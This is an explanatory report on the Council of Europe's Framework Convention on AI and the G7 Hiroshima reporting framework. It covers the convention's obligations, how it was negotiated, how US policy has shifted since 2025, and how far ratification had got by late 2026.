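# The Council of Europe AI convention and the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework after the change in US policy

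## What are the two instruments, and what changed in US policy?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an international treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. Governments that join it commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Hiroshima Process reporting framework is a public questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 published in 2023. The US helped to write both, mostly under President Joe Biden. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration withdrew from dozens of international bodies and attacked much of what other governments were doing about AI. It seems never to have announced a decision to leave either instrument. Both still existed in December 2026, but that does not show that they affect what governments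 or companies do.

### The institutions and the vocabulary

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The US is not a member, but it has had observer status since 1996 and has joined some of the organisation's treaties, including the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

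The G7 is a much looser group, made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU also taking part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its presidency passes to a different member each year, so it tends to hand long-running technical work to other organisations. For AI, it has turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that collects data and drafts policy standards. The US is an OECD member and the largest contributor to its budget.

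A state joins a treaty in stages. Signing formally signals support but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations. A signatory has only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by giving notice that it does not intend to join. The George W. Bush administration did this in 2002 with the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. A signatory accepts the obligations later, by ratifying the treaty. For a major treaty, the US president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before ratifying. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it, called its parties, once it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The US has signed the Framework Convention but has not ratified it, so it is not a party.

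The Framework Convention is a treaty, so its obligations fall on governments, which then have to apply or change their own law. The Hiroshima code consists of requests to companies and research organisations, and a company that ignores them breaks no law. The convention therefore cannot bind the US unless the US government acts, but whatever US policy is, an American AI developer can start or stop filling in the OECD's questionnaire without the government's permission.

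### Where the two instruments came from

Preparatory work on the treaty began in 2019, when the Council of Europe set up a temporary committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, spent two years on the text. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 members and the EU drafted it together with 11 non-member states (the US, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See). Companies, civil society groups and academics took part as observers. The foreign ministers of the member states adopted the convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, and the US signed that day.

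The Hiroshima Process is the G7's work on advanced AI, which the leaders began under Japan's presidency in May 2023, at their summit in Hiroshima. Its main product followed on 30 October 2023: the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems. The Code of Conduct asks developers to take 11 actions, in summary:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release.
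2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on each advanced system's capabilities, its limits, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats.
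7. Where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to AI systems that address major problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data that goes into the systems.

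The Code of Conduct as published included no way to tell whether anybody was following it, so in 2024 the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024), a summary from the Italian presidency, reports that experts from business, academia and civil society helped to draft a questionnaire. The OECD tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including the US. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI systems. The G7 members saw the results on 18 September. The remaining work was mostly meant to make the form less of a burden. The OECD was to compare it with existing reporting schemes, cut duplication and build an online interface. "Monitor" is a strong word for the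 result, since organisations choose whether to take part and supply the information themselves.

The reporting framework launched on 7 February 2025, 18 days into Trump's second term. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Reporting Framework*, counts 19 companies in the first batch of reports that April.

### The US record since January 2025

The change in US policy began on 20 January 2025, when Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. Biden had signed it on 30 October 2023, the same day the G7 released the Code of Conduct, and the two overlapped in substance. The revocation had no legal effect on the Code of Conduct or the treaty, but it removed a federal policy with similar aims.

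On 4 February Trump then signed Executive Order 14199, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From and Ending Funding to Certain United Nations Organizations* (2025). Most of the order is about three UN bodies. It ended US participation in the Human Rights Council, barred funding for the agency for Palestinian refugees and ordered a review of membership in UNESCO. But section 3(b) also gave the secretary of state 180 days to review every intergovernmental organisation that the US belongs to and supports, and every convention and treaty "to which the United States is a party". The secretary was to judge whether each was contrary to US interests, whether it could be reformed, and whether the US should leave it.

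A week later, the US refused to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed, including China, India, Japan and Canada. The statement listed priorities, such as wider access to AI and its "sustainable" development, but contained no binding obligations. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

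The US refusal to sign the Paris statement is limited evidence of its position on the Framework Convention or the Code of Conduct, because neither was up for decision there. The UK also refused to sign, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Yet the UK had signed the Framework Convention five months earlier and showed no sign of withdrawing its signature. Vance's speech is better evidence of the US position, because he objected to the general direction of AI regulation.

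The administration came closer to naming the Hiroshima Process in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a short passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, two technical organisations "and others" as sources of AI governance proposals. In it, the administration endorses joint work among like-minded nations but complains that too many of these efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas" at odds with American values. It also complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

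In the collection of reactions by Brookie, Herr and colleagues, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called the Action Plan's phrase about codes of conduct "an apparent jibe" at the G7's Code of Conduct. She may well be right, since the G7 is on the plan's list and its code has that title. The code's introduction also says developers should respect diversity, fairness and non-discrimination, which this administration could plausibly regard as a cultural agenda. But the plan uses the plural and doesn't name a particular code. Most of the G7 code's 11 actions concern things like security controls and incident reports, and the Action Plan itself calls for federal agencies to evaluate frontier models for cyber and biological risks, which is close to the first action on the G7's list.

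Whatever the target, the plan called for the US to stay and argue. The White House told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, which a government can only do in bodies it still belongs to. It is unclear how seriously to take the instruction. Trey Herr, writing in the same collection as Ray, pointed out that layoffs earlier that month had closed the State Department office responsible for countering China in technical standards forums.

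### The memorandum of January 2026

The review under Executive Order 14199 produced its first public result on 7 January 2026, when Trump ordered US withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN, in *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). Few of the 66 are treaties. Law professor Jean Galbraith observed in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that most are informal groups or offices within the UN. The main exception is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which is separate from the similarly named AI treaty.

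Two entries on the list are close to the subject of AI and human rights. The Venice Commission is the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, and the Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The list does not include the Framework Convention on AI, the Council of Europe itself, the OECD or the G7.

Some of these absences are stronger evidence than others. The review covered treaties to which the US is a party. The US has only signed the Framework Convention, so officials could have completed the review without considering it, and its absence from the list is almost no evidence that the administration wants to keep the signature. The US is a member of the OECD and pays a large share of its costs, so the review clearly covered that organisation, yet it was not among the 66 listed eleven months after Trump ordered the review.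 That looks more like a decision to stay, at least for now. The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty to which the US is a party, is also missing from the list. The G7 has no membership treaty to withdraw from.

Section 1(d) of the memorandum leaves the matter open, because Trump's review of the secretary of state's further findings "remains ongoing". The official reasons give little indication of what might come next. According to Karsu's *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the listed bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to US interests. Galbraith noted that the administration gave no separate reasons for individual bodies. She also stressed that the memorandum was an instruction to agencies and did not itself complete any withdrawal. The formal steps came later and one at a time. The Freedom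 Online Coalition, for example, received its letter of withdrawal on 10 February 2026.

Since then the administration has gone beyond the January list. In late September 2026 it gave notice that the US was leaving the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), a Council of Europe body it had joined in 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left GRECO before, and Washington was weighing further withdrawals, according to the Associated Press report *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (ABC News, 2026). GRECO was not among the 66, so the US may leave a body even if it is not on that list. The US has now left two Council of Europe bodies that it had joined as a non-member, and it signed the Framework Convention on the same basis. These withdrawals do not cancel the signature, but they make ratification under this administration seem very unlikely. The administration appears to have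 made no public statement about the convention up to early December 2026.

A later G7 declaration suggests that the US still supports the Hiroshima Process. G7 digital ministers adopted it in Paris on 29 May 2026, and *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the US among the participants. The ministers welcomed the revised reporting framework, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. The revised framework, version 2.0, is a shorter and more structured questionnaire that replaced the first one that month. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* also reports that G7 members reaffirmed their support for the Hiroshima Process.

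Ten months after the complaint about "codes of conduct", the US joined a statement supporting the reporting framework that monitors one. The endorsement committed the US government to nothing and left participation to the companies. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the ministers acknowledged only "certain risks" from AI in the statement and promised an "innovation-friendly approach" to them. Still, the US could have opposed the passage on the framework, as it had opposed the whole statement in Paris the year before. It will have more say over what the G7 does with the Hiroshima Process when it takes over the group's presidency in 2027.

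## What does the convention require, and what did the United States bargain for?

The Framework Convention mostly requires governments to apply existing human rights law to a new technology. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) states that the drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights. Many articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose current law already meets the requirement can keep it and pass nothing new. Guidance to officials and court rulings can also count as measures.

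### What governments have to do

The treaty text, also from the Council of Europe (2024), begins with two general duties. Governments must keep AI consistent with human rights (Article 4) and protect courts, public debate and other parts of democratic government from its misuse (Article 5). Seven principles follow:

- Article 7: respect for human dignity and individual autonomy.
- Article 8: transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content.
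- Article 9: accountability for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Article 10: equality and non-discrimination.
- Article 11: privacy and the protection of personal data.
- Article 12: reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs.
- Article 13: safe innovation, meaning supervised settings in which developers can test systems.

The wording gets weaker towards the end of the list of principles. Parties "shall adopt or maintain" measures on the first five. They are to act on reliability only "as appropriate", and the treaty merely calls on them to act on safe innovation.

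Articles 14 and 15 concern the people affected by AI systems. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to decide who gets housing support. The government must ensure that someone documents how the system works and how the agency uses it, and gives this information to the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, to applicants. Rejected applicants must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must be able to complain to an authority. Procedural safeguards must also be available, and the explanatory report gives human review as an example. If applicants use a chatbot on the agency's website, the government must "seek to ensure" that they know it is not a person.

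The documentation duty, however, applies only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and the information must be sufficient to challenge a decision only if the system made or "substantially informed" it. The Council of Europe report leaves each party to decide what those words mean. An agency whose staff consider an AI score but decide for themselves might argue that the score did not substantially inform the decision.

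Earlier drafts of the convention were firmer than the final text, as legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova shows by comparing the published versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The first draft, from June 2022, gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. The negotiators removed most of these in the draft of July 2023. That draft kept a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the final text replaced it with a government duty to "seek to ensure" notification.

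Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a working procedure. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Whoever assesses a system must repeat the assessment throughout the system's life, keep records and monitor for harm. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and test the system before its first use and after any significant change. Governments can decide how to organise this, for instance by sorting systems into risk classes themselves or by leaving the assessment to the organisations that run them.

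The same article requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself does not ban any uses. A government that makes this assessment and finds no such use has met the obligation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits a list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring.

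To help with the assessments, the Council of Europe has produced a method called HUDERIA, which grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* describes four elements: an organisation analyses the context in which a system will operate, consults the people it may affect, assesses the likely harms and draws up a plan to reduce them. The organisation judges each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people affected, its reversibility and its probability. The early analysis identifies low-risk systems, which don't need the full process.

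HUDERIA is voluntary, and states that have not signed the convention can also use it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) rules out using it to interpret the convention, so a government cannot breach the convention by ignoring HUDERIA. The method was incomplete when that edition appeared in April 2026, and guidance on who is responsible for what was still to come.

Enforcement is mostly domestic. Under Article 26, each party must have one or more independent bodies with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. The parties also meet in a Conference of the Parties (Article 23), which can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and propose amendments. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that (Article 24). The conference cannot impose penalties, and its recommendations are not binding. It must adopt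 its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so the first states to ratify will decide how thorough the reports must be.

One other possible route to enforcement is the European Court of Human Rights, which often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova expects the AI principles to help shape human rights standards in this way. That could eventually matter more than the conference, but only in the 46 member states, so it would not help people in the US or Japan.

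### Whom Article 3 covers

Article 3 sets the scope of these duties. The treaty always covers public authorities, from national ministries to town councils, and private companies acting on their behalf. A firm that screens benefit claims under a government contract therefore falls under all the obligations in any country that is a party.

Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from this activity, but can choose how. A party can apply the obligations in Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, the other measures need not include legislation and may be voluntary.

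By October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed three such declarations under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private actors. The EU made the same choice when it ratified, but said it would do so through the AI Act, with other EU law contributing. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

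When a private employer uses AI to screen applications for its own vacancies, what the convention offers a rejected applicant depends on the country. Norway has promised to ensure, once it is a party, that the applicant has the protections of Articles 14 and 15. In the EU, the applicant has to rely on the AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk. The treaty adds little for that person beyond an international promise to keep such rules in place, and if the EU amends the act, the practical content of the promise changes too. In Ukraine, the applicant cannot tell from the declaration what to expect, because the government might pass a law or endorse an industry code, and either could qualify.

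Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, since even a government that applies the treaty's obligations to companies has wide discretion over how to do so. She has a point, but the choice probably makes some difference to how the reports can be checked. The other parties can check Norway's report article by article, but they have no such checklist for Ukraine's.

The rest of Article 3 consists of exemptions. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. Research on systems not yet available for use is also outside it, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report narrows the security exemption somewhat. The treaty still covers ordinary police work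 unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. But each government initially decides for itself whether its national security is at stake, and no international body under the treaty can overrule it.

The treaty does not create a safety regime for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It sets no technical standards for them and does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, protect a model's files from theft or report accidents to an international body. Article 12 allows governments to impose requirements on quality and security. The drafters recommended technical standards as a useful tool but left others to write them. They took the Hiroshima Code of Conduct into account, according to the explanatory report, but did not turn its 11 actions into treaty obligations.

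### What each side wanted

The fullest account of the talks is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. Hoxtell interviewed seven people in July and August 2025: a government negotiator, two members of the committee's leadership, a European Commission official, an AI expert, a civil society representative and a business representative. The group is small, and nobody can check their memories against the official record. When Stoyanova asked for the negotiating documents in April 2025, the committee's secretariat told her that states' positions were not public.

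The US and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the talks. The Commission was writing the AI Act at the same time and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. It slowed the talks until it received a mandate from the member states in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring. The Biden administration saw the treaty as a chance to get democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly because of competition with China. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and US officials did not want to make international commitments they had no power to carry out.

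The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The Commission wanted to cover them by default but let each state opt out. The US would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, which it could regulate under existing law, and wanted other companies left out unless a state opted in. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the US. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, written during the final talks, describes the same split, so the interviews are not the only evidence for it.

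The outcome was broadly a victory for the opt-in model, as Hoxtell describes it, but the final text is a little stricter than a pure opt-in. Every party must address private-sector risks and, at the Commission's insistence, declare how. The US could sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The Council of Europe justified the two options by citing differences between legal systems around the world.

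The two sides swapped roles on national security, which the US wanted the treaty to cover and the EU did not. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, US officials argued that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, should not be able to join while keeping their security services outside the rules. One of these interviewees was the civil society representative, who had no obvious reason to make the US look good. Article 31 of the final text weakens the US argument, because a country that took no part in the drafting can join only if all existing parties consent. Any one of them could therefore keep China out.

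The Commission had little room to negotiate because EU member states regard national security as their own responsibility and had already insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. The US eventually gave way.

Civil society groups wanted the convention to cover both companies and security services. They agreed with the EU on one issue and the US on the other, and lost on both. Müller reported in *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* that more than 90 organisations had joined the call for this coverage before the last round of talks in March 2024. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, an open letter from a coalition of such groups, made the same two demands. Hoxtell credits the groups with some smaller gains, the impact assessments in Article 16 and the reminder that security activities must respect international law.

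Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry could attend the plenary sessions, but only governments and the EU sat in the group that drafted the text, and its papers were confidential. Civil society groups wrote to the Council of Europe asking at least to observe, but they were unsuccessful. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* reported a claim by anonymous sources that the United States was pressing the Council's secretariat to exclude them. According to Hoxtell, the UK and some EU states also pushed for confidentiality, and the Commission, which had first favoured an open process, gave in. Officials told him that they wanted to move quickly and stop leaks.

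Companies had less reason to object. They wanted a narrow definition of AI in line with the OECD's, consistency with other rules and no new direct obligations. The treaty uses the OECD definition and puts no direct obligations on companies. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but private-sector attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft came out, apparently because companies saw little left to lobby against.

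### Was breadth worth the price?

Critics say the treaty leaves out the uses that matter most. Private companies build most AI systems and use them to choose job applicants or assess borrowers, while security agencies use them for surveillance, where mistakes and abuses can be especially serious. Hoxtell, who is otherwise fairly favorable to the treaty, agrees that the most rights-sensitive uses fall within these gaps.

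The criticism of the convention's national security gap is hard to answer. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, pointed out that the EU's AI Act has the same gap, so EU law does not fill it. General human rights law still applies, but it already did before the convention.

The criticism is weaker when applied to companies, because every party must take some action on them and can choose to do much more. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Still, a government that prefers voluntary measures can probably comply without changing much.

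The defence of the treaty is that a stricter one would have had fewer members. Like the US, Germany, France, Spain, several other EU states and the Commission put wide membership ahead of an ambitious text. The Europeans gave up little by doing so, since the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty said. A stricter text would have most helped people in countries without such a law, but it might have deterred those countries from joining.

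This defence depends on who joins. Hoxtell too considered US ratification "highly unlikely" under Trump, and without it nobody in the US gains the right to obtain documents or file a complaint. If the US never ratifies, the Europeans will have weakened the rule on companies for a country that is not bound by it. They cannot easily strengthen the rule now, because under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it.

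The concession to the United States on private companies was smaller than the dispute suggests. The Commission's proposal would also have let a government exempt its companies, so the two sides were arguing about which rule would apply by default and which governments would have to explain their choice. Governments that want the stronger rule can still adopt it by declaration, as Norway and the EU have. The security exemption was never a concession to the United States, so the US absence doesn't change the case for or against it.

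The rule on companies could still give the Europeans a broader treaty in return for a modest concession if it leads Canada, Japan and the UK, which also wanted the rule, to ratify. If they stay out as well, the compromise will have produced little beyond signatures. By October 2026, none of the three had declared how it would use the flexibility.

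## How far has the convention got without US support?

By early December 2026, 27 months after it opened for signature, the Framework Convention was still not in force. On 23 October, the Dutch government's database entry for it showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Nobody appears to have announced another signature or ratification since.

Governments kept signing the convention after Trump returned to office. Ten of the 21 signatures date from the opening day, Montenegro signed in November 2024, and the other ten came under the second Trump administration. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025), at the Paris summit where Vance criticised AI regulation. Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay signed later that year, as did Bosnia and Herzegovina in December. Armenia and North Macedonia followed in 2026, and Albania's signature on 15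 June brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

Few more signatures can come from Europe. Nineteen of the Council of Europe's 46 members are outside the EU, and all of those except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed. Of the 11 non-member states that helped to draft the treaty, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not signed.

### What is missing

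Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Japan, Canada or another non-member could supply the fourth.

The convention needs ratification by at least three Council of Europe member states to enter into force. No EU country has signed individually, so unless more states sign, these three must come from the 15 other European signatories: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK. The US is not a member state, so its ratification would not have counted towards the three.

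The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

Some web pages wrongly say that the treaty is already in force. An update dated August 2025 to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, says that the treaty had passed the threshold for entry into force and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It lists the UK, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but France has not signed the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, a dated log of changes to the treaty's status, records no ratification before the EU's in May 2026.

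Until the treaty takes effect, no government has to meet the treaty's obligations or report on them, the Conference of the Parties cannot meet, and countries that took no part in the drafting cannot join. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon had expressed interest in becoming observers on the committee that drafted the treaty, but any that wanted to join the treaty itself would have to wait until it takes effect.

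The Council of Europe has promoted the treaty in Latin America and Africa, and Hoxtell credits this effort for Uruguay's signature. The Council has also trained people to use HUDERIA, its risk assessment method, including 100 participants from 30 countries at a course in June 2025. This work needs funding, and the organisation's budget has been under more strain since Russia's expulsion in 2022.

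### Why the EU ratified for its members

The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, at a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It acted alone because its governments concluded that the treaty fell within its exclusive powers. The EU has sole power to conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or change their scope. The draft of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) reasons that the convention covers much of the same ground as the AI Act and other EU laws, so "only the Union should become a party". (The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from EU governments and is separate from the Council of Europe.)

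Ratifying through the EU makes the treaty easier to apply across 27 countries but harder to bring into force. One decision covers the EU's whole territory but counts as one ratification, and the three required ratifications by Council of Europe member states must come from the 19 outside the EU.

The draft decision allows for EU countries to join later. Once the treaty is in force, the EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. With four other parties, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes, which some of the others might find hard to accept. But the parties will negotiate voting rules only after the treaty takes effect, so this plan won't help it reach the threshold.

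The EU was slow too, although it planned to implement the convention entirely through laws it already had. The Commission sent its proposal to the governments in June 2025, nine months after signing. Parliament's committees approved the treaty on 27 January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions (Cepeda and Cunha, 2026, *Recommendation on the draft Council decision*). The full Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. The governments adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) on 21 April. The EU ratified the convention 20 months after signing it.

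Ratification changes little for people living in the EU. Cepeda and Cunha, the members of Parliament who handled the treaty, described it as an international baseline and said that EU law already gave more detailed protection. They noted that the AI Act, unlike the convention, explicitly requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They argued mainly that ratifying would give the EU's approach an international legal footing and encourage other countries to adopt it.

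### Which states could ratify next

The most obvious candidates are Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the UK, Ukraine, Japan and Canada. None had ratified by 23 October 2026.

Switzerland looks unlikely to ratify the convention before 2028. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify it and ordered a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must then consider the bill, and voters may be able to force a referendum.

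Norway and Iceland may have an easier route to ratification. Like Liechtenstein, they belong to the European Economic Area, which extends most of the EU's single-market law to them. In mid-2025, Norway opened a consultation on a draft law to apply the AI Act. Once these countries have the act in national law, they could implement much of the convention through it, as the EU plans to do. If all three ratified, they would meet the condition on member states, and one more ratification would still be needed.

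In the UK, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification, but the government does not need to win a vote. Canadian governments follow a similar practice as a matter of policy. Canada's main obstacle may be its domestic law, since a bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. Japan's parliament, the Diet, must approve the treaty, and Ukraine's parliament must pass a ratification law.

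These seven countries all signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, the Council of Europe's best-known technology treaty, in November 2001, but none ratified it quickly.

| Country | Signed the AI convention | Ratified the Budapest Convention | Years from signing to ratifying Budapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | May 2025 | March 2006 | 4.3 |
| Norway | September 2024 | June 2006 | 4.6 |
| Iceland | September 2024 | January 2007 | 5.2 |
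| UK | September 2024 | May 2011 | 9.5 |
| Switzerland | March 2025 | September 2011 | 9.8 |
| Japan | February 2025 | July 2012 | 10.6 |
| Canada | February 2025 | July 2015 | 13.6 |

The cybercrime treaty required changes to criminal law and police powers, so it was probably harder to implement. Still, it would have been surprising if several of these countries had ratified the AI convention within about two years.

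### The legal position of the United States

The US remains a signatory. The Council of Europe's list still included it in June 2026, and the Dutch database showed no US declaration about the treaty in October. The signature does not expire, so a later president could ask the Senate for consent and ratify without signing again. Congress cannot ratify the treaty without the president. Hoxtell's pessimism about ratification under Trump rests on a single interview, but nothing the administration has done since then suggests that it will ratify.

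As a signatory that has not ratified the AI convention, the US has only a duty not to defeat its purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The US has never ratified the Vienna Convention either, but it accepts much of it as customary law. Ordinary changes in US AI policy seem unlikely to breach this duty. Revoking Biden's executive order, for example, did not stop any other country from carrying out the AI convention.

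The Trump administration could end even this duty by sending a letter to the Council of Europe. The Bush administration sent the United Nations such a letter in May 2002 about the Rome Statute, which the Clinton administration had signed in December 2000. The first Trump administration did the same in July 2019 for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons and which the US had signed in 2013. The UN still lists the US as a signatory of both treaties, with a note about each letter, so being on a list of signatories is poor evidence that a government still supports a treaty.

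Both letters had a clear political purpose. The Bush administration feared that the International Criminal Court would prosecute Americans, and Trump announced the 2019 decision at a meeting of the National Rifle Association, the main US gun lobby. The AI convention has no court and no comparable group of American opponents. That may be why the administration has not sent a similar letter about it, or it may have paid the treaty little attention.

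### Ordinary delay or American influence?

Like the AI convention, the Budapest Convention needed five ratifications, including three by member states, to enter into force. It opened for signature on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004, after ratification by Albania (June 2002), Croatia (October 2002), Estonia (May 2003), Hungary (December 2003) and Lithuania (March 2004). It had four ratifications 27 months after opening for signature, all from member states. At the same point, the AI convention had one, which was not from a member state.

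So the AI convention is behind, but the older treaty took effect without American ratification, which came more than two years later, in September 2006. The Bush administration had supported the treaty, though, and sent it to the Senate in November 2003. This may have encouraged smaller countries.

Changes in EU membership probably matter more. The first five countries to ratify the Budapest Convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, all outside the EU at the time. All but Albania have since joined, and under the EU's current approach they cannot ratify the AI convention themselves. Albania is still outside the EU, but it signed the AI convention only in June 2026.

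Governments also had a stronger practical reason to join the Budapest Convention. Its parties help each other obtain electronic evidence, so ratifying helps a country's police. The AI convention mostly concerns how each government treats people within its own jurisdiction, and ratifying it brings no comparable help from other parties. Early ratifiers can shape the conference's rules, and Hoxtell suggests that other countries may follow to gain a place at the conference, but that incentive is weak while the conference does not exist.

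A more recent treaty suggests that slow ratification is common even with American backing. The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which makes it easier to obtain electronic evidence across borders, opened for signature in May 2022, and the US signed on the first day. Like the AI convention, the protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, but after 27 months only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

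It is plausible that US policy has discouraged ratification, but there is little evidence for it. Hoxtell argues that US absence may make it harder for the treaty to win international support. Governments that depend on trade with the US may also prefer not to draw attention to AI rules that the administration dislikes. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, so such caution would be reasonable. But no government appears to have said publicly that US policy is why it has not ratified. The ten signatures since January 2025 suggest that governments are not embarrassed to support the treaty despite US hostility, although signing commits a government to much less than ratifying.

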